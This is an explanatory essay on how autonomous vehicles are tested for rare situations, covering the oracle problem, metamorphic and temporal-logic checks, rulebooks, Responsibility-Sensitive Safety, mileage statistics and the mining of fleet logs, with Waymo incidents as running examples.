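The textbook example of reading intentions is a ball that rolls into the road, because a child the car cannot yet see may be running after it. A Waymo faced the same difficulty, without the ball, near an elementary school in Santa Monica in January 2026. It hit a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV, causing minor injuries. According to the company's statement, reported in Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026), the car detected the child immediately and slowed from 17 mph to less than 6 mph before contact. Waymo also says that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at a higher speed. Federal investigators are still examining the crash.

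Waymo's figures describe what the car did once the child was visible, but they don't show whether 17 mph was the right speed for passing a double-parked car near a school. Under constant braking, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount over a given distance, whatever the starting speed. A car that slows from 17 to 6 mph could therefore have stopped in the same distance from √(17² − 6²) ≈ 15.9 mph. This calculation ignores the child's movement, but it suggests that approaching about 1 mph slower might have avoided the collision.

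A detection test would miss this, since there is no child to detect when the car should slow down. A test has to measure the car's speed before anyone appears. One version would send the car past the same double-parked SUV twice, once outside a school at the end of the day and once on an industrial estate at night. If the car approaches at the same speed both times, it is probably not using the presence of the school to judge who may be behind the SUV.

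### Are these perception failures?

Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* that decision-making in long-tail scenarios, not perception, has long been the bottleneck. They point out that public datasets and benchmarks have greatly improved perception, that it now copes better with new places, and that companies such as Waymo operate in very different regions. They also introduce KITScenes LongTail, a dataset of a thousand uncommon driving scenarios.

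This is good evidence of progress, but weaker evidence about floods and roadblocks. One of the datasets they credit is nuScenes, and they estimate that driving straight and regular turns make up about 90% of its manoeuvres. A model can do very well on such data without having to tell deep water from shallow.

The other view is that recognising "deep water" is already perception, because the water's depth is as much a part of the surroundings as the distance to a pedestrian. On this view, a description that contains only "water" is incomplete, and a bad decision based on it is mostly a perception error. This argument is strongest for physical properties. It is harder to apply to the hidden officer, whose order still counted although nothing in view showed it. Even there, a developer could have perception report "stop order in force" until the officer waves the car on. The dispute is therefore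 partly about what the description should contain.

Waymo's filings give some support to both sides. In San Antonio the car detected the danger and drove on, which looks like a bad decision, but the danger was described only as "potentially" untraversable, and a firmer estimate of depth might have made the planner stop. The remedy for the construction zones changed both recognition and priorities. The earlier recall over stopped school buses is a clearer case of a bad decision, because the remedy in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* changed what the software prioritised.

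How developers classify a failure determines which component they test:

| Failure | Test of perception | Test of decision-making |
|---|---|---|
| Flooded road | Estimate the depth from sensor data and compare it with the measured depth | Give the planner the true depth and check whether the car stops |
| Closed freeway lane | Report whether the lane is closed | State that the lane is closed, add a hazard in the open lane and check that the car stays out |
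| Officer hidden by traffic | Keep reporting the stop order while the officer is out of view | State that the order is in force and check that the car waits |

Running both tests on the same scenes can separate the two faults. Suppose a team builds 100 scenes with deep water. The car stops in 70 of them using its own perception, and in 95 when the planner receives the true depth. Better perception could prevent up to 25 of the 30 failures, and the other 5 need a better planner. The experiment only works if the planner accepts depth as an input. If it accepts only "water, 30 metres ahead", the team has to change the interface before it can test either perception or the planner.

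*Creating Impactful Autonomous Driving Datasets* (2026) explains that the group behind KITScenes divided its datasets along these lines. KITScenes Multimodal tests whether a model can build a detailed map from sensor data, and scores separately whether it found the map elements and whether it connected them correctly. The LongTail dataset tests decisions, using several possible manoeuvres and people's written reasoning. But one connection in the mapping dataset is which lane a traffic light applies to, and that is knowledge of what an object is for. The group treats this knowledge as part of the map, though others could treat it as part of the decision.

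An end-to-end model may not produce a scene description that testers can correct. They can still change the scene, for example by making the water 5 centimetres deep in one run and 50 in the next, with a submerged kerb as the clue to its depth. If the planned trajectory is the same in both runs, the model has failed to use the clue, but the testers don't know whether it failed to infer the depth or gave it too little weight.

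## Why is it hard to write down the correct answer in advance?

In a simulated flood, testers know how deep the water is because they set the depth themselves. On a real road, nobody has supplied the correct answer in a form that a program can check. Software engineers call this the oracle problem, and it is much older than self-driving cars. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, trace the term "test oracle" to 1978. They imagine a perfect oracle, the ground truth, that always gives the right verdict, and use it to define two properties of real ones:

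- An oracle is sound if every response it accepts is correct.
- An oracle is complete if it accepts every correct response.

A test oracle for a program that squares numbers can accept every correct output and reject every wrong one, because the output must equal the input times itself. When a car faces a worker's STOP paddle, testers usually have to give up one of these properties. If they accept only stops within half a metre of where a human driver stopped, nearly everything they accept is correct, but they reject a good stop five metres earlier. Accepting any drive without a collision would pass almost all good responses, but it would also pass a car that drives past the paddle.

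### Specifying a pedestrian

No formula gives the correct answer for a driving scene, even for identifying the objects in it. Someone defining "pedestrian" for a program might start with an upright shape between 0.5 and 2.1 metres tall, with a head and two legs. A mannequin outside a clothes shop fits this definition, and so does a person on a life-size poster if the program only has a camera image. A child in a dinosaur costume may not fit it, and a worker kneeling beside a manhole doesn't. Adding "alive" to the definition would exclude the mannequin and the poster, but cameras and lidar don't measure whether something is alive.

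Developers therefore specify the class by example. They collect images that people have labelled and train a neural network to reproduce the labels. The examples don't determine the correct label for cases they don't include, and labelling policies differ on what belongs in the class.

Even a perfect definition of "person" wouldn't be enough to determine how a car should respond. A car should avoid a mannequin lying in its lane, although the mannequin isn't a person. It should wait for someone stepping onto a crossing, but drive on when a police officer on foot waves it through.

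Neural networks also make it hard to tell when testing is thorough enough. With ordinary software, testers can measure how much of the code their tests run. This works poorly for a neural network, according to *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022). The network runs much the same code for every image, and its behaviour depends on numbers it learned in training. Some researchers instead count how many of the network's artificial neurons the tests activate, but the survey cites others who doubt that this helps testers find faults.

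Hoss found few explicit definitions of test oracles for driving in the public literature. Besides labels, he lists metamorphic testing and formal specifications as ways to judge perception. Both check properties that should hold whatever the correct answer is. Another approach compares the output with stored commonsense knowledge.

### Metamorphic testing: comparing two runs

Metamorphic testing runs a system on two related inputs and checks whether the outputs are related as they should be. The tester doesn't need to know the right output for either input. For example, if someone adds a condition to a web search, the new results should all be among the old ones. Similarly, a driving model should steer in nearly the same way when given images of the same street in sunshine and in light rain.

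In early 2018, researchers applied this method to Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. Apollo's lidar software first uses a map to discard all points outside the drivable area. A neural network then groups the remaining points into obstacles, and a further step draws boxes around them. A few stray points away from the road, caused by an insect or by sensor noise, should therefore not make an obstacle on the road disappear. If O is the set of obstacles the software finds in the original frame, and O′ the set it finds after the researchers add stray points, the relation is

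O ⊆ O′

which means that every obstacle in the first set must also be in the second.

The researchers drew 1,000 frames at random from Baidu's recordings, scattered 10 extra points outside the drivable area in each, and ran the software on both versions. They did the same with 100 and with 1,000 extra points, for a total of 6,000 runs. To keep the check simple, they compared only the number of obstacles detected, and a pair of runs failed if the software detected fewer in the altered frame.

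| Points added | Pairs of runs | Pairs that failed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 27 (2.7%) |
| 100 | 1,000 | 121 (12.1%) |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 335 (33.5%) |

A frame normally contained more than 100,000 points, so even the largest addition was less than 1% of the frame. In one frame, the software no longer detected a pedestrian after the researchers added just ten points. In another, it no longer detected three cars after they added 1,000. They reported the problem to Baidu on 10 March 2018, and Baidu confirmed it nine days later.

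The researchers found these 335 failures without labelling a single frame, but the total doesn't measure how often a car would have overlooked an obstacle. A drop in the number of detected obstacles shows that at least one of the two outputs is wrong, but not which, because the obstacle that disappeared may have been a false detection. Comparing totals also hides cases where the software loses a real obstacle and adds a false one. The experiment also left out Apollo's tracker, which follows obstacles from frame to frame and might have kept track of an obstacle that was missed in only one frame.

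Consistent errors go undetected. If Apollo misses a pedestrian in both frames, the relation still holds. A model that ignores the worker and follows the green light will do so in sunshine, rain and dusk, so it will pass every relation that requires its output to stay the same. To expose the error, testers need a relation that requires the output to change. For example, when the worker turns the paddle from STOP to SLOW and waves, the car should start moving. The paired tests for deep and shallow water, and for traffic lights on a pole and on a lorry, also require a change.

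Testers need world knowledge to choose such relations, because they have to decide which changes should matter. Even a relation that looks purely geometric can contain a mistake. Engineers testing a drone in simulation rotated all the objects around it, which should not have affected its flight, but they left the sun where it was. In some orientations a shadow then fell on the landing pad, and the drone had trouble landing. This revealed a real weakness in the drone's vision system, but not one the engineers had set out to test.

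### Temporal logic: checking one frame against the next

Video supplies related inputs without any editing, because each frame shows almost the same scene as the one before. Balakrishnan, Puranic and colleagues, in *Specifying and Evaluating Quality Metrics for Vision-based Perception Systems*, used this similarity to check two common detectors, YOLO and SqueezeDet, without labels. They wrote their requirements in a temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must be true before, after or until something else happens. USC Viterbi, the University of Southern California engineering school where several of the team worked, reported in 2019 that most violations came from objects the detectors had missed or misclassified. The detectors also often reported objects that weren't there.

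A later tool from researchers at USC, Toyota and Arizona State University runs such checks while the car is driving. One of the requirements that Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021), in *PerceMon*, give for it can be put into words like this:

If an object has confidence above 0.8 and lies well inside the picture, the previous frame must contain the same object with confidence above 0.7.

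The part of the requirement about the picture prevents false alarms from objects crossing the picture's edge. A pedestrian who steps out from behind a van can still cause one by appearing in the middle of the picture. Suppose a detector reports the worker with a confidence of 0.90 in the first frame, misses the worker in the second and reports the worker again with 0.88 in the third. The third frame violates the requirement because the detector did not report the worker in the second. If the detector never reports the worker again, there is no violation, since the requirement applies only to objects the detector reports.

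An object's box must also overlap its box in the previous frame by at least 30%. A box 60 pixels wide that moves 40 pixels sideways overlaps its old position by a third and passes, but one that moves 45 pixels overlaps by only a quarter and fails. Whether the 45-pixel move is an error depends on how fast the object really moved and how many frames the camera records per second.

Checks on an object's class are closer to the failure in the Tempe crash, where the software kept reclassifying the woman it hit. Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022), in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, propose requiring a system to assign a class to a new object within one second and keep it until the object disappears. They count it as a violation when SqueezeDet relabels a cyclist as a pedestrian in the third of six frames from the KITTI dataset. But the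 six frames cover only 0.2 seconds, so someone who reads the requirement as giving the system a full second to settle on a class would accept the change.

They also suggest a looser version, in which the system must classify the object correctly in at least four out of five frames. To check this, a tester needs to know the correct class, which again requires a label.

Their tool also found mismatches in KITTI's own labels, so temporal checks can reveal faults in the reference answers people supplied as well as in a detector's output. They are much weaker against an error that stays the same. To keep the formulas short, Hekmatnejad and colleagues assume that the detector always detects the objects. If it never detects the worker, there is nothing for the formulas to check. A detector that calls a mannequin a pedestrian or reads STOP as SLOW in every frame also passes.

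### Commonsense monitors: comparing the output with stored knowledge

An error that repeats in every frame can still clash with what people know about the world. *Monitoring Opaque Learning Systems* (Gilpin, 2019) describes a monitor that uses such knowledge to check scene descriptions. Given "a wall crossing the street", the program separates the actor (a wall) from the action (crossing) and assigns the action to a basic type, here "move". It looks up the actor in ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts, and applies a rule that anything that moves must be animate or be propelled by something. A wall meets neither condition, so the monitor rejects the description and prints the reason. The rule allows for context, such as a storm, in which a tree can hit a car even though it normally can't.

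Gilpin tested the monitor's driving rules on 24 cases, which combined four traffic light states, three car actions, and the presence or absence of a pedestrian. The monitor judged all 24 correctly. This is weak evidence, because Gilpin wrote both the rules and the cases, and she expects lower accuracy with the more complex rules that a real vehicle needs. She also asked 100 online workers to rate 40 of the monitor's explanations. The average rating was 3.94 out of 5, so they found the explanations fairly convincing, but they didn't check the monitor against real scenes.

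Checking labels against stored knowledge doesn't catch errors that fit that knowledge. In her slides, Gilpin applies a monitor to a nuScenes label for an adult pedestrian 1.64 metres tall. The monitor accepts the label because adults are often found walking on streets and the size is about right. It would presumably accept the same label on a mannequin of that size standing on the pavement. The same problem arises with traffic signs. *AUTO-DISCERN* (2021), which describes a driving system built on commonsense rules, gives the example of a speed limit of 35 misread as 85. Knowing that the car is in a city is enough to catch that mistake, but not a misreading of 35 as 45.

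A monitor can also reject a correct description because the scene is unusual. If its database contains only stop signs on posts, it will flag a stop sign in a person's hand as an error. This is a serious drawback in long-tail scenarios, where the car most needs to report something unexpected.

Language models, which learn from large amounts of text, hold far more everyday knowledge than anyone could write as rules. In *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (2023), such a model receives a list of the objects a car has observed and assesses whether each one could influence the car, whether the car can drive safely near it, and whether it could cause an unsafe manoeuvre. The model flagged a green balloon because the car might mistake it for a green light. But it can't flag a worker whom the detector has left off the list.

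Evidence from other road users can fill some of these gaps. *Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning* (Kimbrell, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses default rules with exceptions, such as "drivers typically stop at a red light" and "irresponsible drivers don't always". If several cars leave a lane at the same place, far from any junction, the program infers an obstacle there even when the detector has reported none. This can reveal the detector's error even if it misses the obstacle in every frame, as long as there are other cars to observe. The paper treats an obstacle as the only explanation for the lane changes, but drivers also leave a lane when it is about to close.

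Their program also infers a red light from a stopped vehicle ahead. At the roadworks junction, the cars in front have stopped for the paddle even though the light is green, so a rule like this might change "green" to "red". The car would then be right to stop but wrong about the light. It would pass a test that checks only its driving but fail one that checks its description of the light.

Some newer end-to-end models state their reasoning in words before they output a trajectory, and this allows another kind of check. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) uses AI models as judges of whether the trajectory fits the stated reasoning. Its measure is F1, which combines precision and recall:

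F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best judge reached an F1 of 0.82 when its input included the car's position relative to its lane, and 0.61 when its input was only the raw trajectory points. Some errors remained with both kinds of input. In one example, a model planned to keep its distance from a slow vehicle and accelerated slightly. People rated this as consistent, but a smaller judge wrongly classified the car as closing the gap each time. A model that writes "the light is green, so continue" and drives past the worker is also consistent, so it should pass.

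### Can traffic law serve as the oracle?

Traffic law already specifies much of what drivers must do, so it seems like a ready-made test oracle. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes work by Harper and co-workers, who turned the clauses of an official highway code into logical statements that a program can check. Unlike a consistency check, a written rule can expose an error that never varies, such as a car driving past every STOP paddle.

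The rule is hard to write. A programmer might begin with "drive on at a green light" and "stop when a flagger shows STOP". These rules conflict at the roadworks junction, so the first needs an exception for when a flagger directs otherwise. That exception needs its own exceptions, because the paddle may be facing the crossing traffic or leaning against a van, or an ambulance behind the car may need the space. The programmer must also define "flagger" and "directs", which are no easier to define than "pedestrian".

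Ranking the rules reduces the number of exceptions, because the program can give priority to the more important rule when two conflict. Censi and co-workers developed this idea in a 2019 paper on "rulebooks", which *A Language for Autonomous Vehicles Testing Oracles* (2020) cites. Each rule in a rulebook assigns a number to a trajectory, with zero for full compliance and higher numbers for worse violations. When the rules form a simple ranked list, the program compares trajectories on the top rule first and moves down only if they tie.

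The following invented numbers apply such a list to the worker under the green light, with a lorry close behind the car.

| Rule, most important first | Drive on | Brake hard | Brake gently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't hit a person (number hit) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Avoid collisions with vehicles (number of collisions) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Obey the flagger (metres past the stopping point) | 30 | 0 | 1 |
| Obey the traffic light (violations) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

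All three trajectories tie on the first rule. Hard braking is worst on the second, because the lorry hits the car. Gentle braking is better than driving on, since overshooting by one metre is a smaller violation than overshooting by thirty. If the designers rank obeying the flagger above avoiding collisions with vehicles, hard braking is best. The verdict therefore depends on the ranking, and traffic law rarely provides a ranking that covers every pair of rules. Rulebooks also allow designers to leave some pairs of rules unranked, but then the test may not determine which of two trajectories is better.

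Under a strict ranking of rules, a very small difference in risk can decide the answer. If the second rule scores the probability of a collision, and that probability is 0.002 for stopping and 0.001 for driving on, the program ranks driving past the flagger above stopping. Designers can avoid this by ignoring differences below some threshold, but they also have to choose the threshold.

A ranking of goals can also leave people out. Gilpin's slides rank four goals: the passenger's safety, how safe the passenger feels, comfort and efficiency. The passenger counts as safe if the car continues as before and avoids threats, defined as large moving objects nearby. This works for the slides' Tempe example, where something is crossing the road. But under the same goals, the car would have no reason to stop for a worker standing still with a STOP paddle.

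**Responsibility-Sensitive Safety.** Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems, took a different approach in 2017 with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It turns a few principles of careful driving into formulas, including keeping a safe distance, not cutting in recklessly and taking care where the view is limited. For a car following another, the minimum safe distance is

d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² / (2b₁) − v₂² / (2b₂)

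where v₁ is the speed of the car behind and v₂ the speed of the car in front. The car behind may accelerate at up to a during its reaction time ρ, and then brakes at b₁ or harder. The car in front brakes at b₂ at most. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

With both cars at 15 m/s (54 km/h), a reaction time of 1 second, a = 2, b₁ = 4 and b₂ = 8 m/s², the distance is 15 + 1 + 36.1 − 14.1 ≈ 38 metres. A program can check this at every moment of a drive without a stored answer. But if b₁ rises to 6 m/s², the distance falls to 26 metres. Whether a car can count on braking that hard depends on its tyres and on whether the road is wet, so the formula is reliable only if its values are chosen with that knowledge. Testers also need knowledge of the world where the view is limited, because they have to assume how fast someone might come out from behind a parked car. If they assume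 that a child could sprint out from behind every parked car, no car can drive at a normal speed in town.

The hard stop in front of the worker also gets a different result under RSS than under the ranked list. Under RSS, the driver behind is responsible for keeping a safe distance, so if the lorry was too close, its driver is to blame and the car has followed the distance rule. Under the ranked list, the collision counts against the car regardless of blame. A car that ignores the paddle but passes the worker at a safe distance breaks none of RSS's distance rules.

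To apply the rule "obey the flagger", a test program must have information on whether the person is a flagger, whether the paddle is meant for this lane, whether the order is still in force, and which state's law applies. In a simulation, testers can store these facts when they build the scene, and the program can then check the rule reliably. For a drive on a real road, someone usually has to watch the recording and enter them. Barr and colleagues likewise treat a human as the final source of oracle information when automated methods fall short. Taking the facts from the car's own perception would be less work, but the car's mistakes would then carry over into the test. If the car reports the worker as an ordinary pedestrian and drives past under the green light, the test will not detect that it disobeyed a flagger.

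## How can rare situations be found or produced for testing?

Testers need a scene with a flagger in it to apply a rule about flaggers. They can drive until they meet one, search existing recordings, or produce the scene on a closed track or a computer. Driving needs the least preparation, but it takes a very long time to cover rare events.

### How many miles would road testing take?

If a car fails at an average rate of r failures per mile, the probability that it drives n miles without a failure is about e^(−rn). To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below r, testers need a failure-free distance that a car with rate r would complete only 5% of the time:

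e^(−rn) = 0.05, so n = −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3 / r

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this reasoning to deaths on US roads. The rate for human drivers was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so r is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ and n is 275 million miles (443 million kilometres). A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to drive that far. If one death occurs along the way, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.74 and the distance rises to about 435 million miles.

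Measuring a rate takes far longer than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculate that testers would have to observe 96 deaths to estimate the death rate to within 20%. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are much more common, with 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about 3.9 million miles without one would show that a car's injury rate is below the human rate.

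The formula also works for a single kind of scene. If a car meets the scene f times per mile, testers need about 3 / (f × q) miles without a failure to show that it fails in less than a fraction q of those encounters. Suppose a car meets a STOP paddle under a green light once every million miles, and the limit is one failure in 100 encounters. Testers then need about 300 encounters without a failure, which takes about 300 million miles. This is more than Kalra and Paddock's figure for all road deaths, and it covers only one kind of scene. The calculation also holds only if the software stays the same throughout, but developers update it often.

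### The heavy tail of surprises

Road testing also lets developers find failures and fix them. Whether this makes a car safe depends on how many kinds of failure there are. Koopman (2018) showed this in *Software Risk and Autonomy* with two imaginary cases. In both, a car meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles, and engineers test it for a billion miles.

| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
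|---|---|---|
| Average distance between surprises of one given kind | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Surprises during the test | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Kinds that occur during the test | Practically all, about ten times each | About 1% |
| Distance between surprises once engineers have fixed every kind they met | Very long | 1.01 million miles |

In the second case, a billion miles of testing and about a thousand successful fixes make the car only 1% better. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed, because the rare kinds together account for a large share of the total.

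Engineers can tell the two cases apart by checking whether surprises repeat. They can estimate the probability that the next surprise will be of a new kind by taking the share of surprises so far whose kind has occurred only once (the Good–Turing estimate from statistics). This share is close to zero in the first case and about 99% in the second.

Koopman put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" on his slide, since nobody had counted the kinds of surprise on real roads. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) provides some related evidence. It fitted a curve to large sets of recorded trajectories and found that, in both human and automated driving, large deviations from normal behaviour followed a power law closely, with an average R² of about 0.97. Extreme deviations are far more common under a power law than under a bell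 curve. But a heavy tail in how far vehicles deviate from typical behaviour doesn't establish that there are 100,000 kinds of scene.

The argument also assumes that each fix removes only one kind of surprise. A car that learns that people can overrule traffic lights may then cope with flaggers, police officers and firefighters. If each of the thousand fixes in the second case removed 50 kinds, half of the 100,000 kinds would be gone and the distance between surprises would double to 2 million miles. In his summary of the argument, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman accepts that generalising from observed cases to classes of unusual situations will help. He also calls for cars to detect that they have met a surprise.

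It is uncertain how well fixes generalise. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* describes two scenes that each contain a person, a pole and a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground and someone is resting a hand on it, the car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and then go. If a worker is holding the pole up, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign. A developer may have thousands of images of each element but none of the combination that changes the right response. Koopman adds that training on a known problem can also fail, citing a school district's unsuccessful attempt to help Waymo's cars learn to stop for school buses.

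### Known and unknown hazards

The car industry has a standard for failures of this kind, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). It covers hazards that arise when no part is broken, but the specification has a gap or the system doesn't perform well enough. Its 2021 draft gives the example of a system that cannot handle uncommon road signs because nobody specified them. Adding a backup part may not help with such hazards because, as the software company itemis points out, a second camera of the same type has the same weakness as the first.

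ISO 21448 sorts scenarios into four areas:

| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Not hazardous | Area 1 | Area 4 |
| Hazardous | Area 2 | Area 3 |

Suppose a developer has never considered that a bus might hide a police officer who has told the car to stop, and the car would drive on. That scene is in Area 3. It moves to Area 2 once a test or a collision reveals the problem, and to Area 1 once engineers have changed the car and shown that the remaining risk is acceptable. Developers try to shrink Areas 2 and 3, but they cannot list the scenes left in Area 3, so they have to estimate its risk.

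*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) explains how the standard does this in an example about automatic emergency braking. The hazard is that the car brakes for no reason and another vehicle hits it from behind. Such braking must not happen more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. If a country's drivers cover 500 billion kilometres a year and have 100,000 rear-end collisions, they average 5 million kilometres between collisions. By the formula above, testers would need about 15 million kilometres without unnecessary braking to show with 95% confidence that the car meets that limit.

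This calculation treats failures as independent, which is doubtful when all the cars in a fleet run the same software. Five of Waymo's six ramp-closure incidents in Phoenix happened on a single day, so a test that ended the day before would have recorded only one.

The distances also become impractical at higher levels of automation. Betschinske and colleagues report that a draft of another standard, ISO/TS 5083, describes a similar amount of road driving as appropriate for Level 3 as for current Level 2 systems, although the same statistical method would require an unfeasible distance. They assessed the published methods for reducing road testing and found that all had gaps or other substantial shortcomings and that none could fully replace driving on real roads.

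### What do fleet crash rates leave open?

Companies accumulate far more miles once their cars carry passengers. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) warned that it might be impossible to measure safety accurately until many driverless cars were on the road. Thousands are now on the road, so researchers can compare their crash rates with those of human drivers.

An early comparison of self-driving cars with human drivers covered too few miles to be conclusive. According to Kalra and Paddock, Google's fleet, which later became Waymo, drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015 and had 11 crashes, seven of them too minor to require a report to the authorities. At the human rate of 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, we would expect 2.5 crashes over that distance, or about 5 including an estimate of unreported crashes. The fleet's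 other four crashes are compatible with either figure. Blanco and co-workers analysed the same fleet and found that it might have fewer crashes with only property damage than human drivers, but they could draw no conclusion about injuries or deaths.

The distance needed for a proper comparison depends on how rare the outcome is. Suppose a fleet's true rate is 20% below the human rate H. With the statistical test that Kalra and Paddock use, the fleet has about an even chance of demonstrating this after

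n = 0.8 × 1.645² / (0.2² × H) ≈ 54 / H

Comparing a self-driving fleet with human drivers would take 70 million miles for injuries and 5 billion for deaths. Waymo's June 2026 recall covered 3,871 cars. If each drove 100 miles a day, they would cover about 141 million miles a year, so the injury comparison would take six months and the death comparison 35 years. A difference would show sooner if the fleet were much safer or much more dangerous than human drivers.

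A fleet can have a low average injury rate and still respond very badly to one kind of scene. Suppose the human rate is 0.77 injuries per million miles and the fleet's rate in ordinary driving is half that, 0.385. Suppose also that a car in the fleet meets a worker with a paddle once every million miles, and one in 50 of those encounters ends in an injury. This adds 0.02 injuries per million miles, for a total of 0.405, which is still 47% below the human rate. If human drivers injure someone in one of every 10,000 such encounters, the fleet is 200 times as dangerous to these workers.

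Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, describe this problem as risk transfer, in which total harm falls but some of the risk moves to other people. They also stress how hard it is to find a comparable group of human drivers. A taxi fleet that works in a few cities with mild weather has a different mix of roads, weather and vehicles from the country as a whole. Kalra and Paddock's death rate also includes motorcyclists, who die about 20 times as often per mile.

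Crash rates also leave out dangerous behaviour that causes no crash. Waymo's closed-lane incidents in autumn 2026 would not have raised its crash rate, yet they led California to bar its cars from freeways.

### Searching driving logs

A fleet's recordings already contain many rare scenes, and finding them is quicker than driving more miles. Waymo described its method when it published *WOD-E2E*, its research dataset of rare situations. A program first searches the recordings using labels attached by other software, such as detected objects, their predicted paths and a map, with separate criteria for most of the eleven categories. One criterion for construction is a uniformed pedestrian directing traffic, so the worker with the paddle should qualify. The foreign object debris category includes flooded roads, animals and large boxes. For the "Spotlight" category, Google's AI model Gemini searches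 for unusual objects.

In a case study, Waymo applied these criteria to 6,391,012 miles of driving. The program kept 6,888 miles, or 0.1%. People then reviewed the selection and kept about 30% of it, roughly 2,070 miles, or 0.03% of the total. Waymo's page for the competition based on this dataset, *Vision-based End-to-End Driving*, gives the frequency as less than 0.003%, which would be at most about 190 miles. The mileage figures support 0.03%, so the competition page probably has an extra zero.

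Scenes that make up 0.03% of the distance driven would occur about once every 500 miles, assuming a speed of 30 mph. Each scene lasts 20 seconds, in which a car at that speed covers a sixth of a mile, so 2,070 miles would contain about 12,400 scenes. A fleet that drives a million miles a week would meet about 2,000 such scenes a week, though each kind of scene can still be extremely rare.

Other researchers define a rare scene by its effect on the car. In *nuReasoning*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of 20,000 scenes from recordings by Motional, a driverless-car company. They kept a scene only if something unusual meaningfully changed the car's behaviour, for example by making it brake, yield or change lanes. A man in a dinosaur costume would qualify if he stepped into the road and made the car stop, but not if he stayed on the pavement.

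They divided the recordings into 30-second clips and had Gemini 3.1 Pro score each one for difficulty from 1 to 10, using footage from the front camera. Human experts reviewed the clips that scored 5 or more and confirmed 81.72% of them as long-tail scenarios. This rate can't be compared directly with the 30% that people kept from the output of Waymo's program, because the two teams used different definitions and Motional's engineers had already filtered the recordings before Gemini scored them.

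Selecting scenes by behaviour removes many irrelevant oddities, but it can also remove useful tests. If the recording car drove past the worker without slowing down, a strict reading of the criterion would exclude the scene because the car's behaviour didn't change, even though it shows the failure that developers need to find. The criterion also excludes scenes in which the right response is to keep driving, such as a lorry carrying unlit traffic lights. A car that brakes for everything unusual could pass a test set without such scenes.

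### Do the filters miss what they don't recognise?

A model that hasn't learned what a STOP paddle means may not mark the worker holding it as unusual, and the scene then never reaches a human reviewer. Waymo's criteria depend on labels that software attached to the recordings, so the criterion for uniformed pedestrians may miss the scene if the software labeled the worker as an ordinary pedestrian. In nuReasoning, Gemini gets only front-camera images, which wouldn't show an ambulance approaching from behind.

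The published figures of 30% and 81.72% don't answer this objection, because they measure the filters' precision. The objection is about recall, the share of all rare scenes that the filters found. Measuring recall requires checking the scenes they discarded. Waymo also used Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare datasets for rarity, and it rated WOD-E2E well above the others. That comparison has the same weakness, because an AI model may give a low rarity score to a scene whose meaning it has missed.

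Checking the discarded recordings would not take very long. Waymo's program found 2,070 miles of rare driving and discarded about 6,384,000 miles. Suppose reviewers want to show that it missed no more rare driving than it found, which would mean a recall of at least one half. The missed scenes would then make up at most 0.032% of the discarded distance. By the rule of 3 / r, reviewers would need to watch about 9,300 randomly chosen miles and find no rare scenes. At 30 mph, that is 310 hours of video, or about eight weeks' work for one person at normal speed. They would actually need to watch more because neighbouring miles resemble each other. They would also have to recognise the rare scenes themselves, and a flagger is easier to spot than a street closed by a police operation without tape or cones.

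Developers can also search for signals that don't require a model to understand the scene, such as hard braking, a safety driver taking over, a long unexplained stop, or several other cars leaving the same lane. To test the filter, they can hide 100 known flagger scenes among the recordings and count how many it returns. If it returns 60, its recall for flaggers is about 60%, although it may do much worse on scenes that nobody knew to include.

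### Staging, simulating and generating scenes

On a closed track, testers can place a worker with a paddle beside a traffic light and repeat the scene as often as they like. The car uses its real sensors, brakes and tyres. Staged tests are safer than waiting for the scene to occur on a public road, but they take a lot of time and money. Koopman notes that they only test situations somebody has thought of, and he makes the same objection to simulation, which is much cheaper to repeat.

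One way to produce rare situations is to combine conditions systematically. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) lists 21 driving behaviours and combines each with descriptions of the road, weather and other conditions. Each combination produces a family of scenes with pass and fail criteria. The number of combinations grows quickly as conditions are added. Ten conditions with three possible values each give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations, or about 1.24 million across the 21 behaviours.

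Testers often reduce the number of scenes by requiring only that every pair of values occurs together at least once. For ten conditions with three values each, 15 scenes are enough. But the roadworks scene is difficult because it combines a STOP paddle, a green light and a lorry close behind. Three conditions with three values each have 27 combinations, and 15 scenes can include at most 15 of them, so this combination may be missing.

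The same paper proposes, as future work, applying its list to a fleet's recordings. Developers would then see which behaviours and conditions their cars have already encountered, and so which scenes they need to produce.

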